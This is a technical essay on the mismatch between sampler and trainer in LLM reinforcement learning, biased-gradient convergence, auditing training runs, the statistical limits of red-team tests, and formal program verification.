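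In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the resulting error in the gradient. This limit grows with the square of the text's length. In their runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, which raises the limit by a factor of 9 to 16.

In real runs, the difference between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities varies widely from token to token. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model for text, images and sound, reports that one or a few tokens often trigger a collapse. The sampler gives such a token a probability above 0.4, while the trainer gives it as little as 0.01. For the other tokens in the same text, the average difference is around 0.001.

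Yu and colleagues traced the largest differences to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A rounding difference can change which experts process a token, and the two programs then do different calculations. In a model without experts, the differences were small, about the size BF16 rounding would produce. Most were also small in a mixture-of-experts model, but a few were very large, and these got larger when the programs used different experts at more layers.

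### Experiments that remove the mismatch

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch between the training and inference programs to BF16. BF16 became the standard format because its wide range prevents overflow and underflow, but it has three fewer fraction bits than FP16, so its rounding is eight times coarser. With FP16 in both programs, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller.

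To test the effect on training, they collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Every problem was within its reach, so a sound method should get close to 100%. They ran the experiment in two separate software frameworks. With BF16 and no correction, accuracy peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in the other, then collapsed. With FP16 it reached 99%. The starting model scored about the same in either format, so FP16 didn't help by making the model itself better at mathematics. (Before comparing anything, they had to fix a bug in one framework's version of the training method.)

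Changing the format also changes the trainer's arithmetic, which leaves some doubt about the cause. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) removes that doubt by changing only the sampler. Its tool, VeXact, generates text with the same model code and the same order of addition as the trainer, so the sampler's probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. The comparison run uses ordinary vLLM.

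The clearest test used the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and made only one update from each batch, so every text came from the current weights. When vLLM generated the texts, the reward began to fall after step 280.

| Sampler | Final training reward | Final score on competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.255 (was 0.574) | 0.067 (was 0.293) |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A second test used GRPO, which takes several updates from each batch and compares the new probabilities with the old ones. Many programs have the trainer recompute the old probabilities instead of using the sampler's. In a run that did this, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, and much later to almost zero. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. During the first decline, the KL divergence that programs usually log looked almost the same as in the VeXact run, because it compared the trainer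 with itself. Programs should instead log the difference between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities for the same tokens and the same weights.

VeXact's developers also checked whether each update raised the probability of tokens from better-than-average answers and lowered it for tokens from worse ones. In the first ten steps, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way in a run with ordinary vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

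### Where the papers disagree

Qi and colleagues call precision the root cause, but Zhang and colleagues found that a run in FP16 collapsed much as it did in BF16. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ helped, and the mismatch stayed small. They suspect that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions of high curvature, where rounding errors have more effect. Their remedy keeps the learning rate constant at first, then halves it at regular intervals of about 1.8 times the step at which responses suddenly get longer. This schedule kept training stable in both formats. In one model, responses suddenly got longer around step 110, and an interval of 204 steps worked, while 250 only delayed the collapse.

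The results from VeXact and from Zhang and colleagues can both be right. A collapse may need both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it, in which case removing either one prevents it. A run with no mismatch and a deliberately high learning rate would help show whether large updates can cause a collapse on their own.

The benefit of FP16 is also in dispute. Qi and colleagues saw clear gains on a version of the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Yu and colleagues tested three mixture-of-experts models, one of the same family and size, and FP16 raised the average score by 0.03 to 0.27 points. Much of FP16's advantage in the earlier paper came from preventing collapses. Yu and colleagues' uncorrected runs didn't collapse and finished with better average scores than the starting models, so there was less for FP16 to improve. More precise arithmetic also can't guarantee that two programs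 choose the same experts.

Li and colleagues argue that the mismatch has two parts with different behaviour. Many large systems let the sampler keep writing with old weights while the trainer moves on. The gap in log probabilities is then

log π_new − log μ = (log π_new − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ)

where π_old is what the trainer would compute with the sampler's old weights. The first bracket is the policy lag, which comes from the updates since the sampler last received new weights. The second is the numerical discrepancy, which comes from rounding. In their runs with an 8-bit sampler, the discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token throughout, while with an outdated sampler the lag grew a hundredfold. The lag can feed itself, because a larger lag makes the next update less accurate, and a bad update increases the lag.

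The experiment tested two corrections. Importance weights multiply each token's gradient by π/μ, capped here at 2. Score centering subtracts the average of ∇log π, weighted by the sampler's probabilities, so that a constant reward has no effect. In the example with outputs A and B, that average is 0.08, and subtracting it gives the correct value of zero. The table shows each model's accuracy after 40 steps and its distance from a normally trained model, in units of the noise floor. Accuracy started at 8.2%, and normal training raised it to 46.5%.

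| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 units, 26.4% | 345 units, 0.2% |
| Importance weights | 0.74 units, 43.2% | 4.5 units, 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 units, 46.5% | 31.7 units, 12.2% |
| Both | 1.1 units, 46.0% | 2.1 units, 32.0% |

Score centering is therefore enough for rounding errors but not for old weights. Before choosing a correction, a team has to know how much of the mismatch comes from each, which it can measure with one extra pass of the trainer at the old weights.

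The claim that rounding errors stay constant is based on short runs of small models. Li and colleagues stopped at 40 steps to avoid collapses, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw the mismatch rise at around step 300, in runs designed to have no lag. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*, also saw it grow steadily in a mixture-of-experts model, in both BF16 and FP8, and attribute this to growing differences in which experts are selected.

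### What the remedies cost

Importance weights are the oldest remedy. In theory, they remove the error. In the example with A and B, the weights are 0.5/0.52 and 0.5/0.48, and the average becomes zero. But the exact weight for a whole text is the product of all its token weights, which may be 22,000 or 1/22,000, so a few texts can dominate the gradient. Programs therefore weight each token separately, cap the weights, or discard texts whose weight is too high. Each method brings back some of the error. Qi and colleagues estimate that importance weighting takes about 25% of training time, because the usual implementation needs an extra pass through the model. In their BF16 tests, capped token weights delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Whole-text weights with a cut-off did prevent it, but training was slow and stopped improving at 95%, compared with 99% for FP16.

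Where the cap sits also matters. If the trainer gives a token probability p, and the two programs' log odds for it differ by ε, the weight is

p + (1 − p) · e^ε

With ε = 1, the weight is 2.55 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99, so a fixed cap of 2 affects only the first, even though the disagreement is the same size in both cases. Yu and colleagues lower the cap as p rises, to 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p). On their smallest model, this raised the average score from 30.99% without correction to 34.78%, while a fixed cap of 2 gave 31.40%. At first, the cap for very confident tokens was so close to 1 that rounding in the stored probabilities triggered it, and the score dropped to 29.02% until they set a minimum for the cap.

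Importance weights correct the gradient, but they leave what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. Training optimizes the model's parameters for the trainer's arithmetic, but users get outputs computed with the sampler's arithmetic.

Making the two programs produce identical results solves both problems. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how its developers went through every kernel in vLLM and the trainer TorchTitan until the results matched exactly. A small Qwen3 model then reached a higher reward in fewer steps, but the run was 2.4 times slower. The model's code also still exists in two copies, and any slight change to one would bring the mismatch back.

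| Remedy | Remaining mismatch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capped importance weights | unchanged, but with less effect on the gradient | about 25% more training time, and some error from the cap |
| FP16 in both programs | about 24 times smaller | no loss of speed, but a narrow range that needs extra safeguards |
| FP32 for sampling only | small enough for stable training in one test | sampling nearly three times slower |
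| Identical kernels | none, if both programs use the same weights | 2.4 times slower in vLLM's demonstration |
| Lower learning rate | stays small | slower learning if the cut comes too early |

Some teams accept a larger mismatch in exchange for speed. Generating text can take about 80% of the time in reinforcement learning, and Qiu and colleagues at NVIDIA sped it up by up to 44% by sampling in FP8. With capped importance weights, an 8-billion-weight model learned as well as it did in BF16, but its accuracy was noticeably lower without them.

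Another option is to replace the theorem. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which also described the optimum in OpenAI's 2019 run. With the sampler μ as the reference, the formula implies

β · log( π(y)/μ(y) ) = R(y) − V

for every text y, where β is the strength of the penalty and V is a constant for each prompt that they estimate from a group of samples. Their method adjusts π to make the two sides as equal as possible. If V is exact, the best policy satisfies the equation for every text, wherever the text came from, so the method doesn't need on-policy samples. Training worked even when the sampler was 400 updates behind. The mismatch is still there, but it no longer violates a condition. The proof does rely on the estimate of V, and on μ being the probabilities that the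 sampler really used.

### Checking a run by repeating it

If a run repeats exactly, someone else can check it. The team saves the weights at regular intervals and publishes a fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if even one bit changes. An auditor loads one copy, repeats the training up to the next, and compares fingerprints. A mismatch proves that the two runs differed, for example because a chip miscalculated, somebody changed a setting by hand, or the data were not the ones in the record.

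The auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole run. If the run has 1,000 stretches, repeating 50 random ones takes about 5% of the original computation. If 5% of the stretches are faulty, the chance of missing them all is about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%. If only one is faulty, the chance of missing it is 95%.

To check a run by repeating it, the auditor needs the same code, data order, random seeds and number of chips. Theauditor usually also needs the same type of chip and software versions, because Thinking Machines Lab warns that its repeatable results may change with a different GPU or library. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the sampler must also generate the same texts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding kernels like those from Thinking Machines to SGLang for this purpose. An auditor can also take the generated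 texts from the log and repeat only the gradient calculations, but this leaves the sampler unchecked. In private training, the auditor would need the seed for the noise, and anyone who has that seed can subtract the noise and remove the privacy protection.

When a run doesn't repeat exactly, the auditor has to decide how much difference to allow. Small differences grow as training continues, so it is better to compare single steps from saved weights than long stretches of the run. Even then, an error smaller than the allowed difference can go undetected.

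Repeating a run exactly checks it against its own code, so the repeat reproduces any bug in that code. If OpenAI had repeated its 2019 run bit for bit, the second run would have flipped the same sign and produced the same model that wrote explicit text, and the fingerprints would have matched. An exact repeat would also fail to reveal privacy code that adds too little noise or reward code that reads the chain of thought.

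To find such a bug, the auditor needs an independently written reference program, like those used to check how a run is split across machines. That program will almost certainly add numbers in a different order, so its fingerprints won't match even if both programs are correct. The auditor then has to go back to comparing single steps within a tolerance.

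## What can still be claimed once a mismatch is found

If a check finds a mismatch after training has finished, the theorem as stated does not cover the run. A slightly weaker conclusion may still follow, depending on the kind of guarantee and what the team knows about the fault.

### Errors that gradient descent can absorb

The table shows how three faults affect a training run on the loss f(x) = x²/2, whose gradient is x, with a step size of 0.1 and a start at x = 1.

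| Fault | Effect of each step on x | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | multiplies it by 0.9 | x is about 0.00003 |
| Every gradient is too large by 0.01 | moves it towards −0.01 | the loss is 0.00005 |
| The sign is reversed on a random 8% of steps | multiplies it by 0.916 on average | x averages about 0.00015 |
| The sign is reversed on every step | multiplies it by 1.1 | x is about 13,800 |

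The 0.916 is 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 1.1. Occasional reversals only slow the training, and x keeps shrinking on average as long as fewer than about half the steps are reversed.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove a general version. They split the gradient that the code uses into the true gradient, random noise that averages zero, and a systematic error b. They assume that for all weights w

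‖b(w)‖² ≤ m · ‖∇f(w)‖² + ζ²

where m is below 1. The term with m allows an error in proportion to the gradient, and ζ allows a fixed one. Suppose the loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant μ, and the step size is at most 1/L. Without noise, the loss after T steps then obeys

f(w_T) − f* ≤ (1 − ημ(1 − m))ᵀ · (f(w₀) − f*) + ζ² / (2μ(1 − m))

The first term on the right shrinks to zero, and the last one is an error floor that more training can't remove. With the constant error of 0.01, μ is 1, m is 0 and ζ is 0.01, so the floor is 0.00005, exactly the loss in the table. (Noise adds a further term and tightens the limit on the step size.)

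When 8% of signs are reversed at random, the average gradient is 0.84 of the true one, so the systematic error is 0.16 of the gradient. That makes m about 0.026 and ζ zero, and the theorem still applies. When every sign is reversed, the error is twice the gradient, m is 4, and the theorem doesn't apply. When m is below 1, an error proportional to the gradient is shorter than the gradient, so the average step still goes downhill.

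A bounded error can make training diverge if the loss doesn't satisfy the inequality. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a loss whose slope is 1 everywhere beyond x = 1. If the code subtracts 2 from every gradient, it computes a slope of −1 there, and x grows forever at any step size. A weaker theorem in the same paper covers this case, but it only limits the average squared gradient to about 4, which is uninformative because the squared gradient of this loss never exceeds 1.

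The effect of an error also depends on the training method. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation, compares plain gradient descent with accelerated methods, which use momentum to converge faster, on smooth, convex losses. In plain gradient descent, an error of size δ adds only δ to the final bound, however long the run. In accelerated methods, the error's contribution grows in proportion to the number of steps, and a lower bound shows that no accelerated method can avoid this. An error of one millionth could therefore add an amount on the order of 1 after a million steps.

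*A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) allows for more kinds of noise and error, but its bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the run unless the step size is small enough. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) covers methods with adaptive step sizes. In its experiments, the effect of a constant error persisted, while an error that shrank in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the step number, did not slow convergence.

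### Guarantees that a single violation breaks

In the example above, one reversed step in 10,000 would multiply x by 1.1 once, and the next step would almost undo it. But in private training, if the code omits the noise from one step in 10,000, an attacker who sees that update and knows the other records can tell whether the target's record was in the batch. The noise in the other 9,999 steps doesn't prevent this, and the standard proof allows for such an attacker.

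An exclusion guarantee is also false if a grader marks the model down for its reasoning in even one episode. The same fault might have little effect on a convergence guarantee. If it affects only a few episodes, it changes the average gradient by a limited amount, and a theorem with an error term could still apply.

A team can sometimes prove a weaker privacy guarantee for the faulty code. Suppose a program randomly omits all its noise in one run in a thousand. The original ε still holds if δ rises by 0.001, but that increase is 100 times the δ of 10⁻⁵ in the audits described earlier. The privacy code with the batch-size bug also has a true ε, but it is far above the claimed value.

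### The bound on the error needs its own proof

The theorems about inexact gradients assume a bound on the error. The final loss of 0.00005 follows only if somebody has established that the error is never more than 0.01. These theorems can't guarantee a result when there are undiscovered bugs, because the error from those bugs has no known bound.

A bound that holds for any bug is valid but too loose to be useful, because it must also cover a bug that reverses the gradient's sign. If the code clips every gradient to a length of at most 1, and the correct gradient is no longer than that, then no bug before the clipping can cause an error greater than 2. Putting ζ = 2 in the formula gives an error floor of 2, which is higher than the example's starting loss of 0.5.

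Measuring the error is better, but the result applies only under the conditions of the measurement. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines whose chips sometimes miscalculated. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, and copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step. The largest gradient error they saw was 5.1% of the gradient's length. If that were an upper limit, m would be about 0.003 and the errors would hardly affect plain gradient descent.

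They then fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on each machine, this time without copying the weights. The model from the machine with the 5.1% error scored 90.6% on CosmosQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy machine. On another machine, where the measured error had never exceeded about 0.4%, the loss jumped near the end of the run and the model scored zero. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Ma and colleagues warn that measuring the errors slowed the machines and probably made the faults rarer.

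### Do networks tolerate bugs?

Many people who train networks would find this too pessimistic. In their experience, networks learn to compensate for bugs in the code, and there is a fair amount of evidence for this.

*A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) collects examples under the heading "Neural networks want to work". Bernard Widrow's team finished Madaline I, a learning machine of the early 1960s, the night before a technical meeting, where it recognised complex patterns. The team later discovered that about a quarter of the circuitry was defective, including parts connected backwards.

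Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, deliberately put what would normally count as a serious bug into the gradient. Backpropagation passes errors back through a network using the same weights that carried the signal forward, but they used fixed random weights for the backward pass. On handwritten digits, the network's error rate was 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for correct backpropagation. The faulty learning signal began at about 90° to the correct one, but the angle soon shrank because training brought the forward weights into rough alignment with the random ones. According to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, however, the method gets worse as networks get deeper.

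The broadest evidence comes from Jia, Zhong and colleagues, in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*. They made 1,832 faulty versions of a program that classifies film reviews, and of the libraries it uses, by changing small pieces of code such as a plus sign or a comparison. About 60% of the versions ran to the end without an error message, and their median accuracy was close to that of the correct program. This overstates the tolerance somewhat, because some of the changes had no effect on the calculation. In one case, both branches of a condition led to the same result. The study also covers only one small application. (One version reported an accuracy of 884,543, again without an error message, because the bug was in the code that calculated accuracy.)

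The claim is probably right about typical bugs and average accuracy, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because training can only compensate for faults that raise the loss. Reducing the loss won't add missing privacy noise, and if a grader can see the reasoning, training will exploit that access rather than correct it.

Compensation also makes bugs harder to find. Liu quotes an example from Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, in which a program mirrors some training images but doesn't swap the labels "left" and "right". The network can learn to detect the mirrored images and reverse its answers for them, and it still works well. Nobody has a reason to look for the bug, so the finished model contains a workaround that nobody knows about. Karpathy warns more generally that a misconfigured network will usually train but "silently work a bit worse".

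Lillicrap and colleagues proved that their method, which uses random backward weights, converges under certain conditions. That guarantee comes from a new proof about the altered algorithm, and a good test score would not have established it.

*Because It Doesn't Have To* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, compares machine learning to the lower layers of the internet, which don't guarantee delivery, so even complete failure is allowed. On this view, machine learning works so well partly because it comes with no guarantees. A team that advertises a theorem has given a guarantee, and a tolerance for faults doesn't help the team meet it.

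### What tests of the finished model can replace

If the guarantee is about the finished weights, a team may be able to check its conclusion directly. A convergence theorem guarantees that the gradient is close to zero, and the team can compute the gradient at the final weights with corrected code. In the example with the constant error, training stops at x = −0.01, where the true gradient is −0.01. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality then limits the remaining loss to 0.01²/2, or 0.00005, whatever the bug was. For a large network, nobody knows a valid value for the inequality's constant μ, but the size of the gradient is still useful.

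Tests can also put an upper bound on how often the model fails. As with checking random episodes of training, n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who might otherwise call an operation safe because they have seen no complications yet.

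*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests for harmful outputs. The number of responses used in the last row of this table comes from *PosteriorBench* (2026), a study of rare behaviour that drew that many from a small language model for each of its 20 prompts.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
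|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 50 million | 0.000006% | 60 |

If the true rate is one in a thousand, a test with 520 prompts will find nothing 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test suites that the red-team paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, and even it will find nothing 12% of the time. The 50 million responses give much tighter limits, but each applies to a single prompt.

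Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Such a forecast is useful, but it assumes that the trend continues, whereas the rule of three needs only independent trials from the same source as real use.

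Published results often don't support even that claim. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results of zero or nearly zero that AI developers had published. One of OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that were each attempted 30 times, so neither count can go straight into the formula. A reported 0% puts no limit on the failure rate unless the number of trials is also reported. And if an attacker is searching for inputs that make the model fail, the failure rate on randomly chosen inputs is little evidence of whether the attacker will succeed.

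The test must also detect a failure when one occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was whenever a trial reports no harm. If a grader detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it can't detect them, no number of trials helps. This applies to privacy and exclusion, because answers from one finished model can't establish either.

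### Rerun, correct, restate or disclose

Only rerunning the training with corrected code can fully restore any of these guarantees. It is also the most expensive remedy, and the new run needs all the same checks as the old one.

Fixing the code and continuing from the current weights takes less compute than restarting, and it can work just as well for convergence. The 100 reversed steps took x to 13,800, and 91 correct steps would bring it back below 1. Continuing with the correct code doesn't restore the other guarantees in this way.

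| Guarantee | If the team fixes the code and continues | Weaker claim that may be provable |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | holds again, if the theorem allows any starting point | the same conclusion with an error term |
| Privacy | standard accounting still includes the faulty steps | a larger ε or δ |
| Exclusion | still false for the run as a whole | a limit on the share of episodes affected |

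Going back to a checkpoint from before the fault avoids this problem, if the team knows when the fault began. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) handle chip faults by watching for suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step, which worked well on models of up to 1.3 billion weights. But *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that the damage from a chip fault may show up only later, or may lower the quality of the final model without ever becoming visible. One machine that Ma and colleagues studied computed everything correctly for 450 steps before its first error, and the change was not visible in the training loss.

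*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that OpenAI tried to remove from GPT-3's training data any text that overlapped with the tests it planned to use, but a bug in the filter left some of the overlaps in. Retraining the model, which has 175 billion weights, would have cost too much, so the team kept it, disclosed the bug and replaced the claim that the tests were unseen with the weaker claim that the overlap had little effect on the scores.

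To support the weaker claim, the team made a clean version of each test by removing every example that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. It then compared the model's score on the clean version with its score on the whole test. In a quarter of the tests, more than half the examples were potentially contaminated, but in most cases the score hardly changed.

The comparison was unreliable for three reading tests because more than 90% of their examples were flagged, leaving too few clean ones. In every overlap the team inspected by hand, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. The team left out several language-modelling tests, some because the training data contained them in full.

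On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the filter flagged 29% of the examples, and the score on the clean ones was 3 percentage points lower. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the team suspected that the flagged examples were easier. The team couldn't prove this and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

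## How much proofs about programs have been worth in practice

Repeating a large training run is expensive, so it would be better to prove in advance that the training program does what it should. *The very idea of program verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces proofs about programs back to Alan Turing, who proved a small program correct in 1948, and to John von Neumann. Computer scientists have argued since at least 1979 about whether such proofs are useful for real software.

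### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof alone does little to make people confident in a theorem. Mathematicians come to trust it by explaining it to colleagues, refereeing it, restating it in their own terms and using it in other work, which exposes mistakes. This can take years, as with Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, in which Heawood found a flaw eleven years later. More recently, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither found a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group backed off only when a third group got the American result.

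De Millo and colleagues argue that other people don't check proofs about programs because nobody can bear to read them. The proof for even a tiny program can take dozens of pages of routine substitutions, and there is no reason to expect it to still hold after one line of the program changes. People can only take such a proof on faith or ignore it.

In the paper, De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and comes back to 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program is formally correct, but not what it will do outside its limits. They also feared complacency. The designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, had left out special provisions for run-time errors because they expected verified programs to have none.

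They also objected that requirements start out informal, so somebody has to translate them into a formal specification, and no proof can show that the translation is right. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Comparing a program with its specification is informative only if people wrote the two independently, but in practice programmers who find a failure adjust one to fit the other. Finally, they saw no reason why proofs about small algorithms should ever add up to a proof about a large system.

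The paper went down well with some people who managed computers for a living. Allan Pomerantz, in a *Letter to the Editor* that November, thanked the journal for explaining why not to pursue formal proofs of programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist known for work on distributed systems, also wrote in. In a note on that reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport credits the paper with excellent observations but complains that it offered a false choice. One option was sensible engineering that ignores verification, and the other was a wildly unrealistic view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. (Lamport admits that there were quite a few of them.)

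### Proofs about programs and the machines that run them

Fetzer (1988), a philosopher, made a more radical objection in *Program verification*. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure. But running a program causes physical events, and deduction alone can't establish what a physical object will do. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform. By the same argument, a proof about a training algorithm can't completely guarantee what happens in a training run.

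Ten researchers in the field replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, denying that verification ever aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a shorter answer to the claim that verifying a real program is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is one that every program meets, the proof takes a single step. This example refutes the claim, but it also shows how little a valid proof can be worth, because nobody learns anything from a proof that a program meets an empty specification.

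A proof narrows down where a program's faults can be. If the proof is valid, any remaining fault must be in the trusted base, such as the specification, the proof checker, the compiler or the hardware. Engineers can then make the trusted base smaller and concentrate their testing on it. Looking for bugs in verified software and noting where they are can test whether the remaining faults are in the trusted base.

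### Looking for bugs in verified software

CompCert is a C compiler. Its core has a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the source code requires, but parts at the start and end of compilation had no such proof.

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Because the rules of C fully determine the output of every program Csmith writes, they could compile the same program with several compilers and compare the outputs. If one disagreed with the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

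Csmith found bugs in CompCert too, but none in the middle end, where most optimisation happens and where all the other compilers had bugs. By early 2011, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six CPU-years of testing. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on the blog of Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, quotes the passage that reports these results.

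One of CompCert's faults occurred even though the proof was valid, because the formal description of the PowerPC chip left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. For a function that needed a lot of memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the error was at least visible.

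CompCert optimises less than GCC or LLVM, the main open-source compilers, so it had fewer places for bugs to occur. Random testing also can't show that no bugs are left. But the same tests found middle-end bugs in every compiler without a proof, which is good evidence that CompCert's proof helped prevent them.

Distributed systems are a harder case because their correctness depends on a network and on machines that may crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers, lost data or returned wrong results.

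They also searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, and found none in more than eight months. All 16 bugs were in what the proofs took for granted:

- **Assumptions about the surroundings.** Most of the bugs were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that no message arrives twice, but the real network could deliver duplicates.
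- **Specifications.** IronFleet's servers were supposed to carry out each client request exactly once. The specification didn't require it, so the proof would have accepted a server that carried out a request twice.
- **Tools.** If the program that searched for IronFleet's proofs crashed, the build software could report that verification had succeeded.

Sixteen serious bugs is a lot for three small systems with proofs of correctness, and anyone who took "verified" to mean "works" would have been wrong. But the bugs were where the practical reply to Fetzer predicts. Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit for testing the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16. Certigrad, the verified training system of 2017, has a similar boundary where its proved code calls an ordinary matrix library.

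### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want proofs about much more than code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either as a proof or as a bound on the probability of failure.

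The guarantee would cover what the finished system does, regardless of how it was produced. If this worked, a sign error in training would matter much less, because the resulting model would fail verification. However, the trusted base would then include a description of the world.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that anyone can write a good enough description. Supporters of the approach have mentioned threats such as AI-designed pathogens. To prove that a molecule is harmless to people, a verifier would need an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of its state. Dickson doubts that either will exist soon, even with help from advanced AI, and expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. A proof about a physical device also fails if somebody alters the device, so users would have to keep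 inspecting it. Dickson's argument is close to Fetzer's objection but spells out the practical difficulties.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that the approach doesn't need an exact model of everything, because a world model can be deliberately cautious and allow for a wide range of possibilities, and the result can be a probability instead of a certainty. That seems right for systems that engineers already model well, such as parts of a power grid. A cautious model helps less with the pathogen, because one cautious enough to trust would probably have to reject nearly every molecule.

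It is easier to prove things about a training program than about a pathogen, because the program runs on machines designed to follow written specifications. Most of the "world model" already exists in chip manuals and language standards. The obstacle has been the amount of work the proofs take.

### The fall in cost

The usual example of how much work these proofs take is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

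Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this. Language models make things up, which is dangerous in most work but does little harm in a formal proof, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine closely.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a joint project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Each library has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass the inputs to it. These tests try only some inputs, whereas Claude had to prove that no permitted input would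 make them fail.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The proofs cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V, an open chip design, and assume a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified them. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude fixed some bugs. It couldn't complete proofs for some other targets. The libraries may still have bugs outside the stated properties and conditions.

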